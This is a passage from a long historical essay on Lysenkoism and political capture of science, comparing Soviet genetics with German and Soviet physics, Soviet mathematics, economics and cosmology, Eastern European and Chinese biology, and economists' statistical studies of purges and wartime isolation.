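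Yuri Zhdanov, who supervised science for the party's Central Committee, criticised Lysenko in the spring of 1948. He then had to confess his mistakes in a letter to Stalin and assure him that he remained "an ardent Michurinist" (*Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee*). In July the government appointed 35 new academicians to VASKhNIL without the customary election, choosing most of them for their support of Lysenko.

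Stalin also edited the speech with which Lysenko would open the academy's next session. Lysenko finished the draft by 23 July, and on the evening of 27 July he and the party secretary Georgy Malenkov went to the Kremlin to get Stalin's approval, according to Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin och Lysenko*. The historian Kirill Rossianov has studied the changes. Lysenko had written that all science belongs to a social class and called genetics "bourgeois". Stalin cut a section on the false foundations of bourgeois biology and generally replaced the language of class with a contrast between "reactionary" and "progressive" science, so the published doctrine was presented as true for everybody.

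About 700 people attended the session, which ran from 31 July to 7 August. Lysenko's speech took up the first day, and attendees spent most of the second visiting his farm to see the branching wheat. Of the 56 speakers who followed, eight defended genetics. One, the botanist Petr Zhukovskii, offered to accept Lysenko's method if it proved effective in practice. Another pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport predicted that biologists would soon understand what genes were made of and that this would have enormous practical uses.

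Until *Pravda* printed Lysenko's speech on 4 August, some of those present believed that the party would leave scientific questions to scientists. In his closing remarks, Lysenko said he had been asked what the Central Committee thought of his speech, and answered that it "has examined my report and approved it". The hall rose to applaud, according to the transcript in *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948). Three of the eight defenders recanted at once and four did so later. Rapoport refused, lost his party membership and did not return to science for about ten years.

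The 48 speeches on Lysenko's side are very weak evidence of what Soviet biologists believed. The organisers had chosen many of the speakers, and others had seen in the previous decade what could happen to dissenters. Iohann Eichfeld, the director who had purged Vavilov's institute, understood the role of genetics in breeding but told the audience that he used Lysenko's methods.

Officials acted within days. On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Michurinist biology. Three days later the leadership of the USSR Academy of Sciences issued a decree, preserved as *Michurinist Biology* (1948), that removed two senior biologists from their posts and abolished a laboratory of cytogenetics, the study of chromosomes. According to *Party Control of Science-Genetics*, the decree also required institutes to rebuild their research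 plans, editorial boards and staff around the new doctrine. Prezent became head of biology at Moscow State University and of the department of Darwinism in Leningrad.

In the autumn of 1948 alone, universities dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. Vladimir Strunnikov, who later led an official inquiry into the history of Soviet genetics, thought that several thousand people had lost their jobs, rank or leadership positions. That total combines very different penalties. At least three biologists killed themselves. Officials also withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and mutant strains that geneticists had spent years breeding were destroyed in many laboratories.

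This was capture in the full sense, because geneticists could no longer choose their own problems, publish their results or find another employer in their field. The session also broke the two mechanisms that had survived the arrests of 1940: the training of newcomers outside the ruling school and the preservation of the minority's skills and materials.

### Genetics under other names

Some genetic work survived, partly because farmers still needed wheat. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov's, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the August session he said his work was based on Michurinist biology, then kept breeding as before. He crossed short-stemmed wheats from several countries, much as the American breeder Norman Borlaug did in Mexico, and produced high-yielding varieties while Lysenko was still in power. DeJong-Lambert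 and Krementsov take this as evidence that the campaign against genetics was less comprehensive than historians had thought.

By presenting his genetics as Michurinist biology, Luk'ianenko preserved the skills needed to correct Lysenko's error. But this also helped conceal the error, because officials could count the success of his wheat in Lysenko's favour. The wheat passed a practical test that speeches could not influence, but other people could learn from it only that the plants grew well, not which theory had produced them.

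Some institutions protected people by complying in public. The physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother, who was president of the USSR Academy of Sciences in 1948, endorsed Lysenko and promised to eliminate "reactionary" biology, though he wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful." In return for his cooperation, the government let him carry out the purge himself, so the academy lost fewer staff than the universities did.

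After Stalin died in March 1953, geneticists got help from scientists whom the state could not easily replace. Physicists had largely escaped a similar campaign because the government needed nuclear weapons. In 1956 and 1957, physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences opened genetics laboratories, and the academy founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk. The institute was part of a new Siberian science city whose founders hoped that distance from Moscow would give them some independence, according to The New York Review of Books. The new laboratories and institute restored the second mechanism, several patrons, because geneticists could again work for someone who owed Lysenko nothing. At Leningrad University, two sympathetic heads of the biology faculty brought back colleagues whom their predecessors had expelled.

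The best-known protest came in October 1955, when three biologists wrote a long memorandum to the party leadership about the damage Lysenko had done. More than 300 scientists signed it or sent letters in support. Biologists had previously written to the authorities individually, without effect. Supporters now included Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg, all future Nobel laureates in physics, and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes. The government could not dismiss the people building its bombs and rockets as easily as it could three biologists. Lysenko lost the presidency of VASKhNIL in 1956.

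The letter probably could not have worked a few years earlier. Nikita Khrushchev, the new leader, had relaxed censorship and reduced repression, and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 had made Lysenko's ideas look absurd even to people outside biology. Khrushchev himself thought the letter outrageous. The public could not read the letter until *Pravda* printed most of it in 1989.

In 1958 the mathematician Sergei Sobolev openly defended genetics at a conference on the philosophy of science. He had been a deputy to the head of the atomic bomb project, and told the audience that nobody could call one bomb idealistic and another materialistic. Kutateladze (2008), in *Sobolev of the Euler School*, points out that the proceedings, published in a large edition, showed Soviet scientists that they could do more than send letters to the Central Committee.

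### Why Lysenko outlasted Stalin

Lysenko's position was weakening before Stalin died. Stalin had learned of the failures of Lysenko's methods, and in 1952 a botanical journal was allowed to criticise his theory of how species form. Pollock (2009), in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, found harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee in these years. He links it to a wider shift in Soviet ideology from loyalty to the party line towards scientific truth as a standard of its own. Lysenko's ally Prezent lost his posts in 1951, but Pollock thinks this had more to do with the campaign against "cosmopolitans", which fell heavily on Jews such as Prezent, than with second thoughts about the official endorsement of Lysenko's doctrine in 1948.

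Khrushchev rescued Lysenko because he had staked a good deal on agriculture and Lysenko again promised large harvests. Pollock adds that Khrushchev wanted to restore the party's authority over experts when nearly every other science was gaining independence. Lysenko remained his adviser after losing the leadership of VASKhNIL, and later regained influence there. In June 1959 Khrushchev praised him before the Central Committee and rebuked the academy's Siberian leaders for putting the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin in charge of the new Novosibirsk institute. In July 1964 Khrushchev threatened to disband the Academy of Sciences.

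The Central Committee removed Khrushchev that October, and Lysenko lost his protector. Commissions from the two academies examined Lysenko's work only after Khrushchev's removal, and reported in 1965 that he had conducted it unreliably. The inspection came 36 years after the four specialists asked for tests. The government dissolved his Institute of Genetics, but he kept his experimental farm until his death in 1976, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine.

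Lysenko's followers kept much more than he did. Lobanov, who had chaired the August session, was president of VASKhNIL from 1965 to 1978. Lysenko's supporters still ran agricultural colleges and even several universities, where they trained more supporters, and an unspoken ban on criticising him lasted until the mid-1980s. Through appointments and teaching, the doctrine had become able to continue without its patron. His removal ended its monopoly, but the people appointed under that monopoly stayed.

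### How much of the hunger was Lysenko's doing

The dates don't support blaming Lysenko for the worst of the famines, although popular accounts sometimes hold him responsible for millions of famine deaths. About six million people died in 1932 and 1933, during drought and crop failure and after the state had forced peasants onto collective farms and seized their grain. Historians still dispute the death toll and how much of it was due to the weather. Even in 1935, vernalized crops covered only about 2% of the total cultivated area, which the Huxley article gives as 105.4 million hectares. The causal link runs mostly the other way, since the crisis made officials desperate enough to believe Lysenko.

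Vernalization covered about 13% of that total at its 1940 extent. If it had reduced the yield by a tenth on every treated field (an invented figure), and those fields were otherwise average, the national harvest would have fallen by about 1.3%. That loss would have mattered in a hungry country, but it would have been far smaller than the effect of collectivization. Nobody knows the true figure, because questionnaires replaced proper trials. The wasted labour is equally hard to quantify.

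Lysenko's responsibility for the famine of 1946 and 1947, in which about two million people died, is harder to judge. He had led VASKhNIL for eight years by then, but the war had just devastated the countryside. He may have done more harm by keeping breeders from developing new varieties. Estimating that loss would require guessing what Vavilov's network of breeding stations would have achieved and subtracting what breeders like Luk'ianenko managed anyway, so any figure would be unreliable.

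The damage to science is clearer but no easier to measure. Borinskaya and colleagues describe biologists using methods at least half a century out of date while molecular biology developed abroad. They say some of the effects persist today because several generations learned biology from Lysenko's school.

### What drove it

Ideology is the traditional explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Stalin believed that organisms inherit acquired characteristics, and the doctrine that surroundings remake living things suited his plans to transform nature and people. But other communist states shared the ideology and behaved differently. Michurinist biology found almost no scientific support in East Germany, and Hungarian scientists were criticising it by 1953. Stalin also cut the most recognisably Marxist argument from Lysenko's 1948 speech. *Lysenkoism in Biology*, from Seventeen Moments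 in Soviet History, cautions that the outcome was less typical of relations between science and ideology than people often assume.

Some historians instead emphasize the role of patrons in Lysenko's rise. Lukas Joos, in a chapter of deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's book, argues that officials in the Ukrainian agriculture ministry promoted Lysenko for reasons of their own and that newspapers merely repeated their views. Olga Elina's chapter compares Lysenko with the Demchinskys, who had earlier offered a rather similar solution to Russia's food shortages. She uses their failure to win acceptance, and his success, to show how much the scientific community contributed to his rise.

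A third explanation is rivalry between schools of biology. Both camps sought allies in the party, and both claimed to be the true Darwinists and Marxists. Zhebrak's campaign in 1945 relied on political manoeuvre as much as on experiments. Rivalry explains why each side kept appealing to the state, but it doesn't explain why geneticists were arrested, which doesn't usually happen to the losers of scientific disputes. Zhivotovsky's *Unknown Lysenko* (2014) goes much further, presenting Lysenko as a founder of plant developmental biology and claiming that geneticists helped to bring about their own defeat in 1948. Borinskaya and colleagues reply that Zhivotovsky ignores facts and distorts quotations.

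Roll-Hansen blames Soviet science policy, which many scientists supported. Under what he calls the practice criterion of truth, a theory's worth depended on its contribution to short-term economic growth, and politicians decided what counted as a contribution. Roll-Hansen (2013) argues that Stalin's will is not enough to explain the 1948 decision, because it was possible only after years of this policy had distorted scientists' judgement. In *Why dogma into science won't go*, a review of Roll-Hansen's book, Turney doubts that planning alone is so dangerous and suspects that it turns into the policing of thought only under rather special conditions.

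Roll-Hansen's account fits the early years well. The 1931 order required only officials who wanted results and a standard of success they could apply themselves, not terror. The account fits 1948 less well, because Stalin overruled scientists whose judgement was sound enough. Leaders of the Academy of Sciences had protested in 1945 against Lysenko's election to its governing body, and biologists from several fields had attacked his ideas at Moscow State University months before the 1948 session. Borinskaya and colleagues think that without Stalin the session would have been one more scandalous campaign, confined to VASKhNIL. By 1948, though, Lysenko had the institutes, titles and national fame that made him worth backing, and he had acquired many of them while his critics were still free to object.

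## German physics, Soviet physics and Chinese biology compared

Scientists other than Lysenko also offered dictatorships a politically approved version of their subject, but most of them failed. Two German Nobel laureates tried it with physics in the 1930s, and a group of Moscow physicists tried it within months of Lysenko's victory in August 1948, under the same ruler. Both attempts failed, and comparing them with Lysenko's helps to show what he had that the physicists lacked.

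Gordin and colleagues describe four steps (purge, recruitment, training and production of the new science) that are convenient for measuring how far each attempt got. They treat the sequence as an idealised pattern, and they found no government that applied it consistently to all its sciences. Purging and recruiting turned out to be easy. In Germany after 1933, ambitious and generally competent people quickly filled the posts of those the government had dismissed.

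Training a new generation of scientists was harder. The Nazis let politics crowd out scientific education, and the war then killed many of the students. The Soviet government trained huge numbers of "red" scientists, but they wanted foreign contacts and international standards just as their "bourgeois" teachers had. When Chinese universities reopened in 1971, officials filled them with peasants, workers and soldiers who had a junior high school education and the right politics. Teachers later had to retrain the graduates to university level. A government could complete the purge, recruitment and training and still not produce a new science. Soviet biology is the clearest case in which a government did produce one.

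### Why "Aryan physics" lost

Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had both won the Nobel Prize for experimental work. They wanted to rid physics of Jewish influence, which in their view included much of modern theory, above all Einstein's relativity. They seemed to get their chance in Hitler's first year in power, when the government drove out perhaps 15% of the country's scientists and made university deans and rectors political appointees with almost dictatorial powers.

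But the purge was part of a "cleansing" of the whole civil service and had little to do with physics. Officials cared about universities mainly because universities taught the young. The Prussian Academy of Sciences, a research body, did not ask its last Jewish member to resign until 1938. A scientist who already had a post could usually keep it by proving "Aryan" descent and showing no interest in politics. Younger scientists had to attend indoctrination camps and join party organisations, but the officials who judged their loyalty paid little attention to their research.

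Supporters of Aryan physics did win some posts. In 1939 Wilhelm Müller, an opponent of modern theory who was not a theoretical physicist, took the Munich chair that the faculty had wanted for Werner Heisenberg. But Lenard and Stark never found a powerful official who needed them. Nazi leaders who despised science had no use for Aryan physics either, and the technocrats in the government wanted weapons, which established scientists could offer. Ludwig Prandtl knew how to design wind tunnels, and Heisenberg held out the prospect of nuclear weapons. According to Gordin and colleagues, this is how established scientists sidelined their "Aryan" colleagues.

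The German physicists who defended relativity only had to make a more believable promise than their rivals. They did not have to show that the theory was true, or even deliver what they offered, since Germany never built an atomic bomb. Lysenko benefited from the same rule in Soviet agriculture, because he promised faster results than the geneticists did. In both countries, officials who could not judge the science backed whoever seemed likely to be most useful to them, which in Germany happened to favour the better physics.

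The Nazi government wanted scientific proof that Aryans were superior. Many physicians, biologists and anthropologists took part in its sterilisation and killing programmes, but they never supplied that proof. When the government had to define a Jew in the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, it relied on religion instead, and it continued its racial policy despite the lack of proof. Physicists prevailed over the Aryan science movement, but the movement's attacks led many researchers to serve the government sooner and more fully.

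### The physics conference that never met

Soviet physicists disagreed more about institutions than about theories. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, traces the quarrel through party and academy archives. Professors at Moscow University complained that members of the Academy of Sciences monopolised journals, privileges and resources, and academicians accused the university of protecting poor science. In 1944 the university's physicists passed over Igor Tamm for the chair of theoretical physics, which he had created and held before the war. After Lysenko's triumph, the university physicists saw a chance to attack the academy.

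In November 1948 the Soviet ministry of higher education drafted a letter asking the party for permission to hold a conference on "idealism" in physics, meaning interpretations of modern theory that Marxists thought denied the reality of matter. The minister, Sergei Kaftanov, and the president of the Academy of Sciences, Sergei Vavilov, were to send the letter jointly. Vavilov edited the draft so that the academy's physicists would take part in the conference. In biology, Lysenko had kept his preparations secret and settled the outcome inside the agricultural academy before the Academy of Sciences could react.

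An organising committee then rehearsed the conference for three months, in 41 long sessions. The university side attended at least twice as often as its opponents and spoke at least three times as often. Its members searched physicists' books for idealism and, from late January, for "cosmopolitanism". They accused individuals, but nobody accused quantum mechanics itself or anyone working on the atomic bomb. In the draft resolution, the committee condemned Abram Ioffe, who had trained many of the country's leading physicists, for grovelling to the West. It also asked for new editorial boards and more money for university research.

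The Soviet physics conference was due to open on 21 March 1949. The committee had printed invitations and reserved a hall for 600 people, but the conference did not open that day. Kojevnikov concludes that it would have changed the ranking of physicists but would not have banned a theory. A new ranking could still have done lasting harm, since Lysenko's school outlived his patrons by keeping control of posts and teaching.

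Physicists have usually attributed the conference's cancellation to the bomb. Kowalski repeats, at third hand in an online post, a story told by Igor Golovin, deputy to Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific director. In the story, Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suggested to Kurchatov that relativity and quantum mechanics needed a purge. Kurchatov replied that the bomb's design rested on both, Beria told Stalin, and the conference was cancelled. In The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, Stalin tells Beria, "Leave them in peace". Borinskaya and colleagues also think only the military importance of nuclear research prevented the conference.

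Kojevnikov found no document to support this story and gives several reasons to doubt it. Kurchatov had not yet tested a bomb, so he had little influence. Even in private, nobody in Soviet politics could argue that correct philosophy might damage correct physics. The Secretariat of the party's Central Committee made the decision, and there is no evidence that Beria or Stalin took part.

The surviving papers suggest a bureaucratic manoeuvre. On 2 April Kaftanov proposed 10 May as a new date, this time without Vavilov's signature. Dmitry Shepilov, the party's head of propaganda, added a brief note saying that the organisers had not prepared properly and should postpone, but named no date. The Secretariat had many decisions to get through on 9 April and approved Shepilov's wording, apparently without much thought. Vavilov seems to have been in the room on other business. In October an official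 sent the file to the archive with a note that the Secretariat had "canceled" the meeting.

Other historians have suggested that officials worried about secrecy, that the academy's physicists won the argument in the committee's last sessions, or that Vavilov secured the cancellation by giving the committee's chairman a high post in the academy. Vizgin (1999) makes the main scholarly case for the bomb as the explanation in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*. He argues that physicists used their weapons work effectively as protection throughout the 1940s and 1950s, and so saved physics from the fate of biology.

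Vizgin and Kojevnikov may both be largely right. Kojevnikov's documents are better evidence about one cancelled meeting than a story retold by several people. But critics on the committee did leave the bomb-builders alone, as we would expect if Vizgin were right. The government also spared Jewish physicists during its antisemitic campaign of 1952 and 1953, and the physicist Lev Landau jokingly credited the bomb with protecting them.

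But the bomb cannot explain why modern physics survived the 1930s, when Marxist philosophers also attacked it and nobody had a weapon to offer. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who worked on the wartime bomb, wrote in The New York Review of Books that it survived because the physicists included people of great courage, such as Ioffe, Tamm and Yakov Frenkel, and no ambitious charlatan like Lysenko. Gordin and colleagues think Soviet leaders didn't interfere because physics mattered too little to them at the time.

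The way physicists shared power may also have helped protect Soviet physics. Around 1930, four of the academy's five full members in physics each represented a major research institution and secured three junior memberships for close collaborators. Kojevnikov infers that they had quietly agreed on this balance. To take over physics, an outsider would have had to defeat several rival groups, whereas Lysenko and his allies ran almost all the main centres of genetics by the end of 1940.

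### Mathematics and economics under the same government

The success of Soviet science is the best objection to the simple claim that dictatorship ruins research. *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (Kragh, 2012) takes as its starting point that severe repression did not cause a general decline, and that Soviet scientists made remarkable advances in the same years. Examples in *The Point* include Moscow mathematics, Landau's physics, important work on semiconductors and the whole science of permafrost. A few scientists found the official philosophy helpful. The physicist Vladimir Fock said it had enabled him to devise a new set of coordinates for general relativity.

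The government still interfered in these fields. In 1936 a major newspaper attacked Nikolai Luzin, a senior Moscow mathematician. His former students joined in, and he lost his academic posts, according to Boldyrev's *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024). From 1937 the police arrested many promising scientists in every subject and shot some of them.

Soviet mathematicians also lost most of their personal contact with the West. Their last big chance to meet foreign colleagues was a 1935 Moscow conference on topology, the study of the properties that shapes keep when stretched or bent. There, Andrei Kolmogorov and the American James Alexander found that they had independently invented cohomology, now one of the field's basic tools. Soviet and Western mathematicians continued to make the same discoveries independently after the contacts ended, which suggests that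 isolation had not misdirected Soviet mathematics.

A government can persecute and isolate a field without capturing it. In mathematics, no official doctrine took control of posts, journals and teaching. Mathematicians also rely less on the state than most scientists do to catch mistakes, because any trained reader can check a proof with pencil and paper.

Soviet economics fared much worse, even though a government that planned a whole economy surely had a use for economists. In the 1920s many Soviet economists worked on equal terms with leading economists abroad. The Moscow institute that Nikolai Kondratiev headed closed in 1928, the government persecuted him and many of the institute's other members, and within a decade most of the rest had given up economics.

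In 1938 engineers from a plywood trust asked the young Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to get the most output from their equipment. His answer, published in 1939, was an early version of linear programming, a method for dividing scarce resources among competing uses. Soviet economists ignored such work or adopted it piecemeal. Western economists quickly took up another Soviet advance, Lev Pontryagin's mathematics for controlling systems that change over time, but Soviet mathematical economists did not.

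By the early 1960s, after many battles with orthodox Marxists, Kantorovich and his allies had won research centres and degree programmes. They still could not study the Soviet economy properly, because censors and secrecy rules kept the data from them. They also could not study market economies impartially. Some expressed their advice, for example that central planning had gone too far, in abstract mathematics.

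Usefulness probably protects a science only as long as its results do not embarrass the people in charge. Economists, unlike physicists, could discover that the economic plan was failing. Officials may value a field's services and still reject its findings, so the bomb only partly explains why Soviet physics was spared.

### How far Lysenko's example spread

Historians disagree about whether biology was an exception among Soviet sciences. Gordin and colleagues say that Lysenkoism did not spread from plant breeding and genetics to other sciences, and an essay in The Point says that would-be Lysenkos appeared periodically but almost always failed. Borinskaya and colleagues describe effects throughout Soviet science, with party ideologists choosing a "Lysenko" for each discipline. At official sessions in 1950, speakers condemned major achievements in biology and praised Olga Lepeshinskaia, who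 claimed to have seen cells emerge from unstructured living matter, and Gevork Bosh'ian, who claimed that viruses and bacteria turn into each other.

These examples show that Gordin and colleagues overstate the point, because the study of cells and microbes is neither plant breeding nor genetics. But it is still biology, and results in other fields were far less predictable. Kojevnikov counts five large "discussions" that attracted Stalin's attention and hundreds of smaller ones, with effects that ranged from extreme damage to none. In linguistics, Stalin intervened in 1950 against Nikolai Marr's homegrown revolutionary doctrine and in favour of the traditional comparative methods that foreigners also used. Scholars in many fields had learned to ask the party to settle their quarrels, but the party did not always side with the radicals.

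Soviet cosmology suffered without any such contest. In June 1947 Andrei Zhdanov, Stalin's chief ideologist, accused Western cosmologists of reviving a "fairy tale" in which the world began from nothing. Party philosophers held that the universe was infinite and eternal, a view they took from Friedrich Engels. At a meeting in Leningrad in December 1948, astronomers were told to explain the reddened light of distant galaxies without invoking expanding space.

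Kragh found no purge of astronomers, no equivalent of Lysenko in astronomy and no ban on Western-style cosmology. But from 1934 to 1958 Soviet scientists published none of the models of the whole universe that Western cosmologists debated. This gap began thirteen years before Zhdanov's speech, so the speech cannot be its only cause. Party philosophers, however, had adopted Engels's view of the universe well before the Cold War. Kragh attributes the gap to political pressure and self-censorship. A physicist could easily avoid trouble by working on something else.

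Landau, Fock and others continued to describe the relativistic models in their books, but only as mathematics, not as possible descriptions of the real universe. This kept the knowledge in circulation and probably helped Soviet cosmology flourish once the pressure eased in the 1960s. Geneticists found it harder to recover because they had lost textbooks, laboratory strains and a generation of students.

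### Eastern Europe

After the 1948 session, almost all socialist countries made their schools and universities teach Michurinist biology, from Soviet textbooks or from books by local followers. The doctrine never won much scientific support in East Germany, where the plant geneticist Hans Stubbe repeated Lysenko's grafting experiments and could not reproduce the effects. In Poland, articles promoting the doctrine disappeared from the mass media after 1956, but in Romania the doctrine lasted until the mid-1960s.

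Poland also kept the expertise it needed to rebuild genetics. The geneticist Wacław Gajewski opposed the doctrine in 1948, and officials then barred him from all contact with students but let him continue his research. In 1956, as political controls loosened, he became a lecturer at the University of Warsaw. Two years later he was leading the country's first department of genetics.

### China from Michurinist biology to the Great Leap Forward

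The Chinese Communists demanded practical results from scientists before they took power. At their base in Yan'an in the early 1940s, they removed researchers and administrators who defended basic science and promoted others who put production and military technology first. Gordin and colleagues call Mao Zedong's approach "revolutionary utilitarianism" because it required political loyalty and immediate usefulness. Roll-Hansen blames a similar standard for Lysenko's rise.

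Luo Tianyu, a party agronomist from Yan'an, took charge of the new Beijing Agricultural University in 1949 and replaced its genetics teaching with Michurinist biology. In the "thought reform" campaign of 1952 and 1953, officials forced scientists elsewhere to renounce Mendelian genetics, cybernetics and several other "bourgeois" theories. Michurinist biology had arrived with textbooks and the authority of the Soviet Union, China's most important ally, so its Chinese supporters could impose it without first winning a scientific argument.

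The Chinese Communist Party reversed its policy on genetics in 1956. Lysenko had just lost the presidency of his academy in Moscow, and Chinese leaders wanted Western-trained experts to help with a twelve-year science plan. In May the head of propaganda, Lu Dingyi, said that the natural sciences had no class character. In August, geneticists and Michurinists debated at a two-week meeting in Qingdao, and afterwards both groups could teach and do research. Genetics had been out of favour for at most about seven years, so many people trained in it were still available.

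Scientists' freedom to criticise policy ended much sooner. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, Mao turned on people who had criticised the party, many at its own invitation, and purged hundreds of thousands of intellectuals. Many of the brightest scientists spent years in forced labour. When Mao launched the Great Leap Forward the next year to multiply farm and factory output, anyone who doubted its methods had recently seen what could happen to critics.

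One of those methods was close planting, which meant setting seeds or seedlings far more densely than usual. Crowded plants compete for light, water and nutrients, so denser planting can raise the yield up to a point but lowers it beyond that. Lysenko had denied in 1947 that plants of the same species compete, which implied that crowding them would do no harm. Geneticists had been free to teach for two years by then, but this did not help farmers, because the order to plant closely came through the party. The same had happened with vernalization in 1931.

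Farming should be one of the easiest subjects in which to correct a false theory, because each year's harvest tests it. In 1958, local officials in China removed this check by reporting harvests that did not exist, and newspapers published one record after another. In September, a county in Guangxi reported about 65 tonnes of rice from a single mu (a fifteenth of a hectare). A good field of that size produced a few hundred kilograms. Officials staged such harvests by having nearly ripe plants moved from many fields and packed into one.

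Officials elsewhere then had to report something similar or look disloyal. Their superiors added up the figures, and the government announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958. The later official figure was about 200 million.

The false figures led to hunger because the state calculated its share from them. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes but reports 200. If the state takes 30% of the reported harvest, it takes 60 tonnes and leaves the village 40. An honest report would have left the village 70.

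The reports also protected the theory. A crowded field that had done badly could be recorded as a success, so anyone who judged close planting by the records would have found strong support for it. When the promised grain did not appear, officials accused peasants of hiding it, much as Lysenko had blamed his failures on enemies. In the summer of 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap at a party meeting. Mao dismissed him and began another campaign against "rightists", which made honest reports even riskier. The grain harvest fell to about 143 million tonnes in 1960.

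Most estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million. Close planting was one cause, probably a minor one compared with the seizure of grain, the forced reorganisation of farming and the transfer of farm workers to steelmaking and construction. Nobody can reliably isolate its effect, partly because officials falsified the records needed to do so. As in the Soviet Union, the link between bad biology and famine was weaker than popular accounts suggest. The clearer lesson is about false reporting, because fear kept close planting in use and also led officials to hide the hunger it contributed to.

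Geneticists suffered again, along with other scientists, in the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, when Mao's Red Guards took over institutes and stopped almost all research. They beat, tortured and killed scientists, and by 1969 the authorities had sent many survivors to farms and factories. Gordin and colleagues stress that the attackers usually chose scientists for their political opinions or background, such as training in the West, and only rarely for their theories. The Cultural Revolution did more damage to research than the import of Michurinist biology had, but it did not impose any one scientific doctrine.

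Weapons work protected Chinese physicists less than it protected Soviet physicists. In 1965 a group in Beijing, many of whom had worked on the hydrogen bomb, began developing a theory of the particles that make up protons and neutrons. They called these particles stratons, in keeping with Mao's view that matter can be divided endlessly. The theory was compatible with the quark model that Western physicists were developing. After the Cultural Revolution began, some of the group still came under attack, and they could not present their theory at an international meeting in Beijing.

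### What the cases have in common

There are too few cases to separate the possible causes statistically, and some of them occur together, since a science that officials find useful tends to attract several patrons. Still, Soviet mathematicians and physicists did excellent work with little foreign contact, so isolation alone was not enough to ruin a field. The economists' experience shows that usefulness did not guarantee safety either. The worst and longest failures came where one authority controlled a field and the people who reported its results had reason to fear giving bad news.

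| Case | Patrons | Usefulness to the state | Outside contact | Independent testing | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aryan physics" in Germany | Few, and weaker than those of established physicists | Little to offer | Shrinking, then cut by war | Experiments and weapons research continued | Gained some posts in the 1930s, then lost influence |
| Soviet genetics | Lysenko's allies held most centres by 1940 and nearly all from 1948; physicists offered shelter from 1956 | Lysenko promised faster results than geneticists | Brief revival in 1945–47, then cut | Questionnaires and official orders replaced trials | Captured from 1948 to about 1965, with effects for decades |
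| Soviet physics | Several rival institutes | Low at first, very high after 1945 | Little from the late 1930s to the mid-1950s | Experiments and, from 1949, bomb tests | Never captured |
| Soviet mathematics | No single school in control | Useful, with little risk of embarrassing officials | Little after 1935 | Any trained reader could check a proof | Never captured |
| Soviet economics | The state alone | Potentially high, but politically dangerous | Little | Secrecy and censorship kept data from researchers | Collapsed from 1928, with a partial revival from the late 1950s |
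| Soviet cosmology | Researchers could move to other topics | Low | Some, through international astronomy | Astronomers abroad tested rival models | Almost no new models from 1934 to 1958 |
| Eastern European biology | Varied by country | The same promises as in the Soviet Union | Varied by country | East German experiments contradicted the doctrine | From a few years to the mid-1960s |
| Chinese biology | The party | The promise of quick harvests | Mainly with the Soviet bloc | Officials falsified harvest reports | Doctrine dominant until 1956; close planting from 1958 |

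## Statistical studies of purges, isolation and dominant scientists

The national histories cannot show how much each kind of interference harmed science, because interference usually coincided with war, poverty or terror. Economists have tried to separate these causes by studying events that affected many scientists, but some more than others.

An experiment to measure how losing a colleague affects a scientist would have to dismiss colleagues at random. Economists instead look for natural experiments, events that come close to this because they affect some people and not others for reasons unrelated to how their research was going. They then usually compare changes in output rather than levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose yearly output rises from 100 papers to 110 in a group of purged departments, and from 100 to 120 in similar departments that were spared. The purge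 probably reduced the first group's output by ten papers a year, even though that output grew. The method assumes that the two groups' output would otherwise have grown by the same amount. Researchers cannot prove this, but they can check whether the groups' output moved together before the purge.

### Dismissed professors and bombed buildings

The Nazi government dismissed professors in 1933 for their ancestry or politics, so a department's losses had little to do with how well its research was going. Göttingen lost many of its mathematicians, for example, while other departments lost nobody. Waldinger used these differences in *Peer Effects in Science* (2009) to test whether the scientists who stayed did worse after losing colleagues. The data cover the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938.

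Professors who stayed did no worse, as far as Waldinger could measure. *Peer Effects in Science* reports no local effect from either the number of colleagues or their average quality. The colleagues a professor relies on most for ideas and criticism may work in another city. In another version of the paper, Waldinger found that professors' output depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, and that the quality of the local faculty was very important for PhD students. Students do not yet have a professional network beyond their university, so they cannot easily replace a teacher who has been dismissed.

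*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings and equipment, using Allied bombing in the Second World War as another natural experiment. It estimates that losing 10% of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies) in the short run, while losing 10% of physical capital reduced it by only 0.05. Output later recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals.

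These results are consistent with each other if most of the harm came from losing the work that the dismissed scientists would have done, and if universities then struggled to replace them. The results do not measure how much the world lost, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad.

The studies are most relevant to training newcomers and preserving skills. Their results suggest that a government can't repair the damage from a purge by paying for new laboratories. They are less informative about criticism, because a professor who has lost the one colleague willing to point out mistakes may publish as many papers as before, even if more of them are wrong.

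The purge of German universities did not single out the opponents of a doctrine, as the Soviet purge of 1948 did, so most theories kept some defenders there. Waldinger's estimates are therefore a better guide to the harm from losing able people than to the harm from losing one side of an argument.

### Science divided by the First World War

When the First World War began in the summer of 1914, scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers largely lost access to one another's recent work. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured this loss of access partly from the arrival dates that Harvard librarians stamped on journals. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s still about 100. The British journal *Nature*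 was never more than about a month late.

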